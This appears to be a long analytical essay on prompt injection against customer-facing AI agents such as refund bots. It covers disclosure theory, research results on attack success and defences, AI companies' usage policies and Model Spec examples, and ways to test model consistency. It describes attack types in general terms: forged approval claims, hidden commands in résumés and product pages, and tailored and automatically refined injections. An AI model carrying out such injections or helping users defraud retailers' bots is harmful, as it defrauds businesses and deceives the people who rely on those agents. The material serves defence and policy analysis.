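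Prompt injection requires only a way to put text in front of the target agent, and attackers can write that text in plain language without knowing how to program. Everyone who builds or deploys an agent has to know about prompt injection, including a car dealership that buys its chatbot from a supplier. Governments can restrict the laboratories and ingredients needed to make a dangerous virus even after the recipe gets out. With prompt injection, they can restrict little except knowledge and skill, and an AI assistant can supply both.

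### The public record

Most of the general knowledge is already public. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a free catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, such as disrupting a system or extracting private data. It describes the main techniques, lists defences and explains their limits. It also points developers to free testing tools such as Garak and PyRIT, and to AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that measures how often planted text hijacks an agent.

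The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranks the main security risks of applications built on language models. Its August guide (OWASP, 2026) describes attack scenarios and ways to prevent them. OWASP says people downloaded it more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours. The guide ranks prompt injection first for the third year running, although recorded incidents alone wouldn't have put it in the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but serious attacks may also be rare so far.

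Security agencies worry more about uninformed developers than about well-informed attackers. David C recommends first making sure that developers have heard of prompt injection. He points out that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves. He fears that companies will repeat the mistake with AI.

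Researchers and AI companies also publish attack methods openly. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) classifies injections delivered through text, images and sound. OpenAI has published an attack email that worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. An assistant that explains prompt injection or names its main types therefore reveals nothing secret.

### When publishing helps the defender

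Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that the computer security maxim "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" can each be right in its own setting. His model sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The examples below apply these cases to refund bots.

| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example |
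|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | Bots can mistake a customer's text for an order |
| Military | High | Low | A message that fools one particular shop's bot |
| Information sharing | High | High | A new attack that works on many models |
| Public domain | Low | Low | An old trick that current models ignore |

The organisers of the 2026 red-teaming competition treated most of their results as information to share with selected defenders but not with the public.

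According to Swire, secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can easily try repeatedly and learn from each attempt. A customer can usually open a new chat with a refund bot for free. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Some targets therefore seem to resist repeated attempts, but stopping most single attempts is still poor protection.

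Swire makes an exception for passwords, private keys and safe combinations. Explaining how safes work can lead to better safes, but publishing the combination to a particular safe mostly helps burglars.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against copying computer security's habit of openness. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because developers can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and spreads automatically. Other flaws are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a boss's voice on the telephone, which nobody can change quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude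 that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

Openness has a downside even for ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that researchers disclosed fully with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets after full disclosure, which suggests that attackers read what defenders publish.

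### Whether the flaw can be fixed

Details are most useful to a defender when the problem is a software bug, because a programmer who knows which line is wrong can correct it. They tend to help less against prompt injection. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. If a customer fools a retailer's bot, the retailer can use the exact message as a test case, but blocking it won't stop reworded versions. Knowing that customers can fool the bot is more useful, because it gives the retailer a reason to limit what the bot can do.

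Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the flaw goes deeper than models confusing instructions with data. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email needn't contain any command to the agent. What matters is whether the approval is real, and an agent that ignores all such statements will turn down genuine refunds. Their argument has three premises:

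- a useful agent must sometimes act on what outsiders tell it
- it can't verify every claim before it has to decide
- an attacker can make a false claim look just like a true one

The proof considers two situations that look identical to the agent, one honest and one an attack. Because they look identical, the agent must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It wrongly blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p* and carries out the attack with probability *p*. The two error rates therefore always add up to 1:

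(1 − *p*) + *p* = 1

An agent that pays 90% of genuine claims of this kind also pays 90% of the forged ones. If it becomes strict enough to pay only 20% of the forgeries, it pays only 20% of the genuine claims too.

This is correct, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the theorem doesn't show that such pairs of situations will always exist. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, the two situations no longer look the same. The argument also applies to a human clerk who has only the email to go on, and companies employ clerks despite this limitation. So the argument is a good reason to add more checks, but a weaker reason to give up on agents.

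Their experiments suggest that current defences handle such cases badly. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause, with one version claiming that the user's assistant had authority to act. Two of Meta's injection filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard for the filters because they look for typical injection wording and had no information about what the user had authorised.

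When the user had asked only for a summary, a Llama model with extra training to resist injection sent an unauthorised reply to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the original model. When an email thread mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one, GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%, but both rates fell to zero once the user had said that outside messages needed approval. Some of the failures therefore come from vague instructions, which are easy to fix.

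Two other theoretical results limit what a model and its filters can prevent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible inside a model that represents trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same way, with no enforced separation between them. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows that, under certain mathematical assumptions, a filter that rewrites unsafe prompts and leaves safe ones unchanged can't remove every attack. This result doesn't cover changes to the model's design, or systems that can reject a request outright. Neither result rules out safeguards around the model, so a deployer may be able to prevent much of the damage even if it can't stop the model from being fooled.

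### Defences around the model

Old telephone networks sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could forge them. The industry eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Narisetty and colleagues compare this to newer defences, in which software outside the model decides which actions go through. They report that one such system, CaMeL, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack without a successful injection of the kind it guards against. An undefended agent completed 84%, and CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

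They also tested Progent, which checks each action against rules about what the agent may do. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed to get past it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they used one small model and one handwritten attack template. Twelve earlier defences, mostly filters and special training, also looked strong until researchers designed attacks specifically for them and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

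*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that withdrawing every tool an injection could use, before an agent reads anything untrusted, prevents injected leaks. An injected leak is one that wouldn't occur if the model ignored instructions in untrusted text. In one example, an agent looks up Alice's account number and then summarises an email, which contains an instruction to send the number to an attacker. If the surrounding software withdraws web access as soon as the agent reads the email, the agent may still try to obey, but the attempt fails. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's plan is fixed in advance and that each injection causes a single action.

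A refund bot can't use this defence directly. It has to read the customer's message before it pays, so withdrawing the payment tool would end refunds. In addition, the proof covers information leaks, not wrongful payments.

David C passes on the more useful rule that a model processing text from somebody should have only that person's privileges. A customer may ask for a refund but can't approve one, so software should check the order before any money is refunded, as Tool-Guard did in the retail tests. Even *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper about detecting injections, calls restricting an agent's powers the strongest protection for agents with tools.

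Each deployer has to make these design choices for its own bot. Swire thinks disclosure helps most when there are many defenders, nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and no authority can order them all to improve. These conditions fit retailers with refund bots well, so an assistant should explain the general problem to anyone who asks.

### How much an answer adds

*Uplift* is how much an assistant's answer adds to what the user could already do without it. For someone trying to trick a bot, it is roughly

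uplift = chance of success with the answer − chance without it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that published knowledge makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use it but couldn't have discovered it. That zone is fairly narrow for an explanation of prompt injection, because the reader still has to turn the explanation into a message. It includes almost every customer when the message is already written, since using it takes only copying and pasting. An expert gains little from such a message because she could have written it herself.

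An assistant's possible answers form a ladder:

1. the concept, such as why a bot may mistake a customer's text for an order
2. families of technique, in general terms, with the defences against them
3. generic test cases, which try to make any bot do something harmless
4. text tailored to a named live target, such as one shop's bot and one customer's order
5. automated refinement, in which software keeps revising the text until that target gives in

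Knowing what AI manipulation is and which general types of technique exist helps defenders far more than attackers. Generic test cases still favour defenders, because a developer needs many of them to cover her bot's weaknesses, while most well-known ones fail for an attacker, who needs only one that works. An unpublished attack that works on many models is an exception, even if it targets nobody in particular. Whoever finds one should report it to the affected companies before telling anyone else.

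The balance between attack and defence changes when text is tailored to a live target that belongs to someone else. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, emails not adapted to the target agent succeeded in 0.67% of cases. The first tailored email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, and automated refinement raised the rate to 96.7%. Tailoring therefore raised the success rate more than refinement did.

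Those figures probably overstate what a customer would gain. The attacker had the target agent's system prompt, which customers don't normally see, and the goal was an unauthorised email rather than a payment. In TACT-Bench, which used retail agents, preparation only about doubled the failure rate.

Tailored text also does little to help defenders. Theories of disclosure are mostly about publishing, which reaches attackers and defenders alike, but an assistant's answer reaches one person. If that person is a customer with a worn coat, the retailer learns nothing until it loses the money. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so a deployer that watches for failed actions can catch them early. An assistant that writes a good first message makes those attempts unnecessary, so the retailer may get no warning.

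Capable models can manipulate other models when instructed to, according to published research. An assistant that refines a message against a retailer's live bot therefore supplies skill and persistence that most customers don't have, and the retailer gains no more from this than from a single tailored message.

For these reasons, tailoring may be a better guide than topic. An assistant that judged requests by topic might refuse to explain prompt injection to a developer, but agree to write a friendly note for a customer falsely claiming that head office has approved her refund, because the note contains no technical words. Filters that look for typical attack wording could easily make the same mistake, judging from Meta's two filters.

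Tailoring is harmless when the text is honest. A complaint that quotes the customer's order number and the shop's policy is closely tailored to its target, but it's persuasive only if the claim is valid. The developer's case is different because she can use a tailored attack to repair her own bot.

The product page doesn't fit the ladder neatly, because an instruction hidden there isn't tailored to any one agent but reaches every shopping agent that visits. An assistant should therefore consider where the text will be used as well as how closely it is tailored to a target. A request for a generic injection to use in a test environment is very different from a request for the same injection to put on a shop's website.

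### Public knowledge and harmless pieces

Refusing to explain the concept or the families of technique is pointless when they are already public, and it only gets in the way of people building agents. But a public catalogue of techniques doesn't mean that a customer who wants an $80 refund for a coat has read it or could turn it into a working message. Swire, quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, observes that the open-source view assumes outsiders already know everything relevant. That may be roughly true of professional hackers, but it isn't true of most customers.

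Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Vassilev and colleagues add that testing models before release can't remove every weakness, but it can make attacks harder than many would-be attackers are willing or able to manage. Refusing to write tailored text probably has a similar effect, at least on ordinary customers.

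A harder objection is that a user can assemble an attack from harmless pieces. She might ask how prompt injection works, then for a few examples, then for a polite message to a shop, and combine them herself. OpenAI's Model Spec accepts a similar risk in its example of a shopkeeper who asks how people shoplift. The pieces help her somewhat, but combining them and fitting them to the target seems to matter most, and a user who can do that well needed less help to begin with.

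If she asks the assistant to combine them, it can judge the conversation as a whole. Leaving out the shop's name doesn't hide much when she has pasted in her order details and the bot's last refusal. Those details aren't proof of bad intent, because a customer with a genuine claim would paste them too. The assistant can still help her write an honest reply.

An AI assistant can't do much about a user who spreads her questions about manipulating a retailer's AI system across several chats or assistants. To stop her, it would have to refuse even basic explanations, and that would hinder developers every day. The retailer is better placed to deal with her, since capping refunds and checking claims against the order record work the same way whoever wrote the message.

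## What AI companies' published rules say

AI companies publish two kinds of rules that affect whether a user can get help tricking a refund bot. A *usage policy* sets out what users may do with a company's products, and the company can suspend people who break it. A *behaviour document*, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution, describes how the company wants its models to respond, and the company trains them to match it.

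A user who sends something the usage policy forbids breaks the policy even if a model agreed to write it. A model may also refuse a request that the policy permits, so Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) explained that some misuse, such as spamming and scamming, is hard to prevent through the model's behaviour alone because it depends on what people do with a text after the model has written it. Many refund tricks are like this. For example, whether a note saying that a supervisor has approved a refund is honest depends on whether the customer who sends it actually received that approval.

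### Anthropic's usage policy

The current version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. The policy applies to everyone who gives Claude input, including people who use other companies' products that run on it. If a retailer builds its refund bot on Claude, the policy therefore covers customers who use the bot.

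Anthropic bans bypassing the guardrails in its own products, so a customer who sends a hidden command to a Claude-based refund bot might break this rule directly. This is uncertain because the retailer, rather than Anthropic, set the refund limits, and because the clause describes prompt injection as a way to get "harmful outputs", which may not include an $80 refund.

If the bot runs on another company's model, no clause bans prompt injection by name, but several general ones could apply. Anthropic's computer security rules forbid users to discover or exploit vulnerabilities in systems, networks or applications without the owner's authorisation. A refund bot is an application, and security professionals consider susceptibility to prompt injection a vulnerability, so a hidden command seems to qualify, though a sad story about a funeral probably doesn't. Anthropic also bans automated tools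 designed to compromise systems at scale, which might cover software that keeps revising a message until it works on one shop's bot after another.

Under the broadest clause, which appears in a list of fraudulent and abusive practices, users may not "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". The clause applies regardless of whether anyone loses money or whether the retailer owes the customer a refund. Anthropic gives prompt injection as an example of bypassing its own guardrails, so it would be odd to argue that the same technique doesn't circumvent a retailer's.

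The word "terms" makes the clause very broad, because a website's terms can prohibit almost anything. If a shop's terms banned messages written by AI, a customer who had Claude write an honest complaint would break Anthropic's policy. I doubt anyone at Anthropic wants that result, and the company presumably doesn't enforce the clause that way.

Anthropic separately bans fraud, including scams, social engineering and falsified financial or employment records. This covers the customer with the worn coat and anyone who wants a forged receipt. Anthropic also forbids impersonating a real entity to mislead "audiences" about where content comes from. A forged order from head office impersonates the retailer, but it's unclear whether a bot counts as an audience.

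Only one clause explicitly treats other companies' AI systems as something a user might manipulate. It bans seeding the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on with content that "misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence". Anthropic's example is a network of sites that pose as unaffiliated and all back up the same claims. A seller who set up ten fake review blogs to praise her kettle would break this rule, even if the blogs contained no commands. A seller who hides a command to a shopping agent on her own product page might not break it, because the page is openly hers. But if she makes the command look as if it came from the agent's operator, it misrepresents its authorship.

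The ban on attacking computer systems has an exception for security research and testing. As long as the work is legal, users may test systems they own or operate, systems whose owner has authorised the test, and systems covered by a bug bounty or a published policy for reporting flaws. The developer in the fifth case therefore doesn't need a certificate or a company's backing to attack her own bot.

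Some of Anthropic's rules constrain the companies that run target agents. If an employer uses Claude to screen or rank applicants, a qualified person must review the recommendation before the employer acts on it, and the employer must tell the applicants that it used AI. The same applies to insurers that use Claude to decide claims, except that they may pay a claim in full without human review. An applicant who wants a human to read his résumé is therefore asking for something Anthropic already requires of its customers. But he will find it hard to complain, because the employer doesn't have to tell him which company's model it used. These rules don't cover the customer with the faulty coat, because retail refunds aren't on Anthropic's list of high-risk decisions.

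Anthropic also makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools and browsers. If a customer builds an agent and tells it to get her refund, and the agent forges an order from head office, she is responsible for the breach. This gives people who deploy agents a reason to supervise them, though it seems harsh if she never saw the forged order.

### OpenAI's usage policies

OpenAI's much shorter *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and, separately, the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". The second ban covers someone else's bot if getting it to disobey its instructions counts as compromising it. That reading is natural for an attack that extracts customer records, but less natural for one that gets a single refund from a bot that otherwise works normally.

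OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't specify whose systems the ban covers. If it covers only OpenAI's own models, it doesn't apply to a shop's bot that runs on a different model. If it covers anyone's systems, a researcher who tests a shop's bot without asking breaks the rule, even if she reports the flaw and keeps nothing. Unless her attacks also target OpenAI's safeguards, the developer doesn't break the rule on either reading, because she asked for the test herself. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has no general exception for authorised research, but it grants some partners exceptions case by case.

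OpenAI's clause on manipulation concerns people. OpenAI doesn't allow anyone to use its services "to manipulate or deceive people", and its examples include deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation. Asking for the undeserved refund is attempted fraud against a company, whether a person or an AI reads the message. If the retailer does owe the money, "fraud" may be the wrong word, but forging an order from head office is still impersonation.

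The clause probably should cover hidden commands in résumés and on product pages, though its wording leaves room for argument. These commands target software, but they also mislead the person, a recruiter or a shopper, who relies on its recommendation. It would be strange if a seller could escape the rule by deceiving a shopper through her software instead of directly.

OpenAI's latest revision, the *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), doesn't clear this up. Its listed changes concern training rival models on OpenAI's outputs, protections for children, high-stakes and national security uses, and services that resell access to OpenAI's models.

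### The Model Spec

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update in December 2025, mostly about teenagers, and another in August 2026 that included guidance on false premises. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the whole document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

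The 2025 edition is still useful because it has many worked examples that resemble the six cases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Individual examples may have changed, so the ones below show how OpenAI was thinking in 2025 and aren't necessarily current rules.

#### Examples for the target

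One of the 2025 examples resembles the Chevrolet incident. A developer has set up the model as a car salesbot with a catalogue of authorised deals, and a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The model should decline. In another example, a shop's bot has no authority to offer free shipping. A customer has asked in her saved preferences for the bot to thank her for shopping there and give her any shipping discount she requests. The bot should thank her but refuse the discount.

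The closest match to the résumé and the product page is an example about a spam filter. A comment advertising a cryptocurrency includes a line telling language models that the comment is relevant and definitely not spam. The model should classify it as spam anyway.

In all three examples the model is the target of the manipulation, so the $1 car is not evidence that OpenAI forbids ChatGPT to help users play such tricks on other AI systems.

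#### Rules for the helper

The most relevant rule in the 2025 edition for a model that receives the request was its ban on facilitating illicit behaviour, which neither users nor developers could override. The model had to refuse to give guidance or actionable steps, or to improve a user's own plan. So if the customer with the worn coat had already written her forgery, the model couldn't improve it either.

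The user's stated intent made a big difference. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb. If she asks only for the volume, the model should calculate it. If she says she wants to build the bomb and needs to know how much explosive to buy, the model should refuse, and it shouldn't condemn the plan and then give her the number anyway. By analogy, a model shouldn't tell a customer that it can't help with fraud and then give her the message she wanted as an "example".

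The shoplifting example dates back to the first edition, presented in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. If a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, the model should list common ones, but it should refuse a request for tips on getting away with shoplifting. OpenAI accepts that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper and calls the result "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". The 2025 edition added that the list should leave out detailed instructions for carrying out the methods. For refund bots, a model following this rule would explain the general types of trick to a retailer but would not write a message that would work on a particular shop. Help seems to start favoring attackers over defenders near that point.

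In the example most like the refused refund, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature so that an insurance claim will go through faster. The user is pursuing a legitimate goal by an illegitimate method. The model should decline to help with the forgery and offer information about appealing the decision, finding a patient advocate or contacting the hospital's billing department. OpenAI marked a refusal that offers no alternatives as a violation. A model that followed this example would refuse to forge an order from head office for the customer with the faulty coat, but would help her write a proper claim.

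The example is an imperfect guide because forging a doctor's signature is serious even if the insurer owes the money, whereas lying to a bot about wanting to cancel your account so you can reach a human is minor and usually not a crime. If the user's intent was unclear and nothing else ruled out an answer, the model was supposed to assume good intentions and comply.

OpenAI also told models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This complicates the developer's case, where asking about the scope of the test looked like a good precaution. The assistant can still follow the rule if it asks only what it needs to know to write useful tests. Asking "Is this really your bot?" would break the rule because its only purpose is to screen her, and it would be a poor screen because a thief would also say yes.

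#### When the model acts for the user

The 2025 edition said that by default the model shouldn't mislead users, developers or third parties. A user could override this rule, but only explicitly. An instruction to "get my refund" therefore didn't permit the model to lie to the retailer's bot. Hacking and deception were also on a list of high-risk activities that an agent could undertake only if its instructions explicitly authorised them.

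If a customer authorises the model to lie so that she can steal the price of a coat, the ban on illicit behaviour still applies. If she only wants the model to say falsely that she plans to cancel her account, the honesty rule itself doesn't forbid it. Claude's constitution is stricter, because a user can't authorise Claude to make sincere assertions on her behalf that it knows are false.

The 2025 edition also required agents to limit disruption to people other than the user, which would include the retailer. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 edition lowers the rule on side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. The change saddened him, but he reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do.

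Other changes support the opposite conclusion. The new edition adds that a model shouldn't get round restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, so a model that may not write a forgery presumably shouldn't ask another model to write it. Newsroom America explains that "care" includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. The retailer and the other job applicants are plainly among those people.

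The five values don't settle the refused refund case, since faithfulness to the customer's intent may favour the trick while honesty counts against it. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

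ChatGPT might not follow even a clear rule. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI admits its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Other developers

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, banned content that helps anyone interfere with Google's services or other people's. It also banned fraud and other deception. It banned getting around safety filters, and gave the example of manipulating the model to break Google's policies. Google allowed for exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, among others.

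The Microsoft Services Agreement of 2023 prohibited users from circumventing restrictions on Microsoft's services, for example by trying to jailbreak an AI system. xAI's policy of January 2025 barred users from circumventing its safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or had the company's approval. Meta's policy for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in 2025, prohibited removing or circumventing safety measures, along with fraud and malicious code. These companies revise their terms, so the details may have changed.

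The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that doesn't restrict how people use the software. Someone who runs R1 on her own computer and asks it for a refund trick isn't breaking any DeepSeek usage policy, though the law still applies to her. Whether the model helps depends entirely on its training, which she can change.

### The six cases under the two policies

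The table shows how Anthropic's and OpenAI's current usage policies apply to the six cases. It splits the developer's case by who owns the bot and the author's case by what he puts on his site.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A trick to get an undeserved refund | Forbidden: content for fraud | Forbidden: deceit and fraud |
| A trick to get a refund that the retailer owes | Forbidden: circumventing another service's guardrails | Unclear: a forged order is impersonation, but other tricks may not be |
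| A hidden command in a résumé | Forbidden: circumventing another service's guardrails | Unclear: depends on whether misleading a recruiter through software counts as deceiving people |
| A hidden command on a product page | Forbidden: circumventing another service's guardrails | Unclear: the same question arises for shoppers |
| Attacks on the developer's own bot | Allowed: exception for systems the user owns | Allowed: the bot isn't another's system |
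| Attacks on a stranger's bot | Forbidden: exploiting vulnerabilities without authorisation | Forbidden: compromise of another's system |
| A visible notice asking scrapers to leave | Allowed: no clause forbids it | Allowed: no clause forbids it |
| A hidden command to scrapers in their operator's name | Unclear: a scraper may not be a "platform or service" | Unclear: may be impersonation |

Three of Anthropic's "forbidden" entries depend on the same broad clause. If Anthropic read "guardrails" narrowly, to mean only safety features, those entries would become unclear. The clause makes no exception for users who are owed money, so it is stricter than the self-help argument supports. But Anthropic usually can't tell which users are owed money, so this strictness is easier to defend as a general rule than as a moral judgement about each customer.

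Both policies allow a truthful complaint in either refund case. They also allow a résumé with a clear layout and accurate keywords.

### Whether companies protect their own products first

AI companies are more explicit about attacks on their own products than about attacks on anyone else's. Anthropic bans jailbreaking and prompt injection by name only in its rule about its own guardrails. It also bans sustained and needless cruelty "toward our models" but has no equivalent rule for competitors' models. OpenAI has detailed rules about extracting its models' hidden reasoning and using their outputs to train rivals, but covers everyone else's systems in one general clause.

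The rules don't necessarily protect other companies' services less than the developer's own. Anthropic's clause about other platforms covers their terms as well as their guardrails, so on paper it forbids more than the clause about Anthropic's own products. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec included an instruction for models not to bypass news sites' paywalls, which protects other businesses. Google's policy named both kinds of service in the same rule.

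There are also good reasons for the difference in wording. A company knows its own guardrails, can see when someone attacks them and can decide who has permission. It doesn't have that knowledge or control when the target is a retailer's bot. Naming a forbidden technique also gives users fair warning before the company closes their accounts. And a successful jailbreak of a leading model could give people dangerous help with weapons or hacking, which is much more serious than a wrongful refund.

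A ban on "manipulating other AI systems" would also be difficult to write, because one that was too broad could forbid adding keywords to a résumé, writing a persuasive complaint or making a web page easier for machines to read. Agents that handle refunds and shopping are also fairly new targets of manipulation. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which addressed cybersecurity and agentic use, is little more than a year old.

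These reasons explain why companies began with their own products, but they are a weaker excuse for leaving the gap open. Anthropic could extend its existing example to say that its rule on other services' guardrails includes prompt injection without the owner's permission. OpenAI could say whether deceiving people includes deceiving them through their agents. Either change would take one sentence, and OpenAI's November revision shows that it can write detailed rules when its own models are at stake. Commercial interest probably explains some of that detail, but it can't be OpenAI's only concern, because the same revision also clarified protections for children.

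## How to test whether models answer consistently

To find out what a model does when a customer wants help tricking a refund bot, testers have to send the model such requests and read its answers. One answer isn't enough, because the model may help one customer and refuse another who has the same problem or words the request differently.

"Consistent" can mean at least four things here:

- the model gives the same answer when a user rewords a request
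- it treats cases alike when they differ only in ways that don't matter morally
- it does what its developer's rules require
- it gives the same answers as other companies' models

A model can have any of these without the others. A model that refuses every request about a bot treats all users alike, but it doesn't help the customer with the faulty coat or the developer who wants to test her own bot. A good test therefore includes pairs of requests that should get different answers as well as pairs that should get the same one.

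### Rewordings and equal cases

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 harmless requests that look risky and generated five paraphrases of each. Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo both refused just under 5% of the prompts. But when the researchers compared each refused prompt with similar ones the model had accepted, 41% of Mistral 7B's refusals scored as badly inconsistent, against 21% of Mistral Nemo's.

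That score measures how differently a model processes the accepted and refused wordings, so it doesn't directly show how often a user gets a new answer by rewording. For refund tricks, it would be enough to measure the share of requests that get help in some wordings and a refusal in others. People should also check the paraphrases, because Anonto and colleagues relied on software to judge whether two prompts had the same intent. "My shop's bot" and "this shop's bot" differ by one word, but only the first implies that the owner has agreed to an attack.

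A model's answers can also vary with the language of the request, though they shouldn't. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, gave four small models paragraphs from Swiss court judgments and told them that the user worked for a national supreme court. One of the models, Apertus, refused 19.3% of the paragraphs in French and 2.5% in German. An equal-case test for refund bots could swap English for French, the coat for a kettle or the retailer for an airline, and count how often the answer changes.

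### Models and their developers' rules

OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the Spec. A grading model reads each answer alongside the Spec and a note on what would comply, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It scores each answer five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

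The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the top score. That may be a coincidence, but a grader from another company would have been more convincing. The suite has fewer than three prompts for each point, and Guo and Wolfe left out agents and trick prompts, so a high score doesn't help much in predicting how a model would handle a refund trick.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why a model may depart from the rules. Training can lag behind a revision of the Spec or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. It also can't cover every situation, and what a model learns may carry over to new situations in unintended ways. Those last two problems seem likely when a user asks for help tricking a refund bot, because the model is the target, not the helper, in the 2025 Spec's examples about tricked bots.

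In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan wants developers to publish results for every behaviour in their specs, but warns that two developers' tests may not be comparable even when they nominally measure the same thing. Anyone comparing assistants should therefore send them all the same prompts.

### The stress-testing study

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write requests in which the values in each pair conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling her company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. They also added versions in which the user leans towards one value, which brought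 the total to over 410,000 requests. The main analysis covers about 300,000 of them.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus then wrote a scale for each request from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers scored all twelve answers on it. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, or about 73%, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000, or about 23%. These requests were meant to cause conflict, so ordinary users would presumably find much less disagreement.

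The more useful finding is that strong disagreement between models can point to gaps in their rules. Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI and shared one Spec, and three judge models checked whether their answers complied with it. All five failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. When five answers differ widely, at least one should comply, so if none does, the rules themselves may conflict.

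In one such conflict, the Spec required models both to assume good intentions and to avoid giving risky information. If a request could serve either research or harm, a model breaks one of these rules whether it helps or refuses. The developer who says a bot is hers puts an assistant in much the same position. If one company's models respond differently to her request, the company should probably check its rules for a conflict before concluding that any of the models is at fault.

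The evidence for this link is imperfect. Any two of the judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, so some of the failures may be misreadings. Verdicts of "ambiguous" also counted as failures, and newer models have since replaced all twelve models tested.

### Resistance and willingness

Prompt injection benchmarks test models as targets of attacks, not whether they help users carry them out. *INFUSE* (2026), for example, put 19 models through 41,824 runs of long tasks with attacks planted in their surroundings, and recorded how often the attacks worked. Zhang's customer-service benchmark also tests models as targets.

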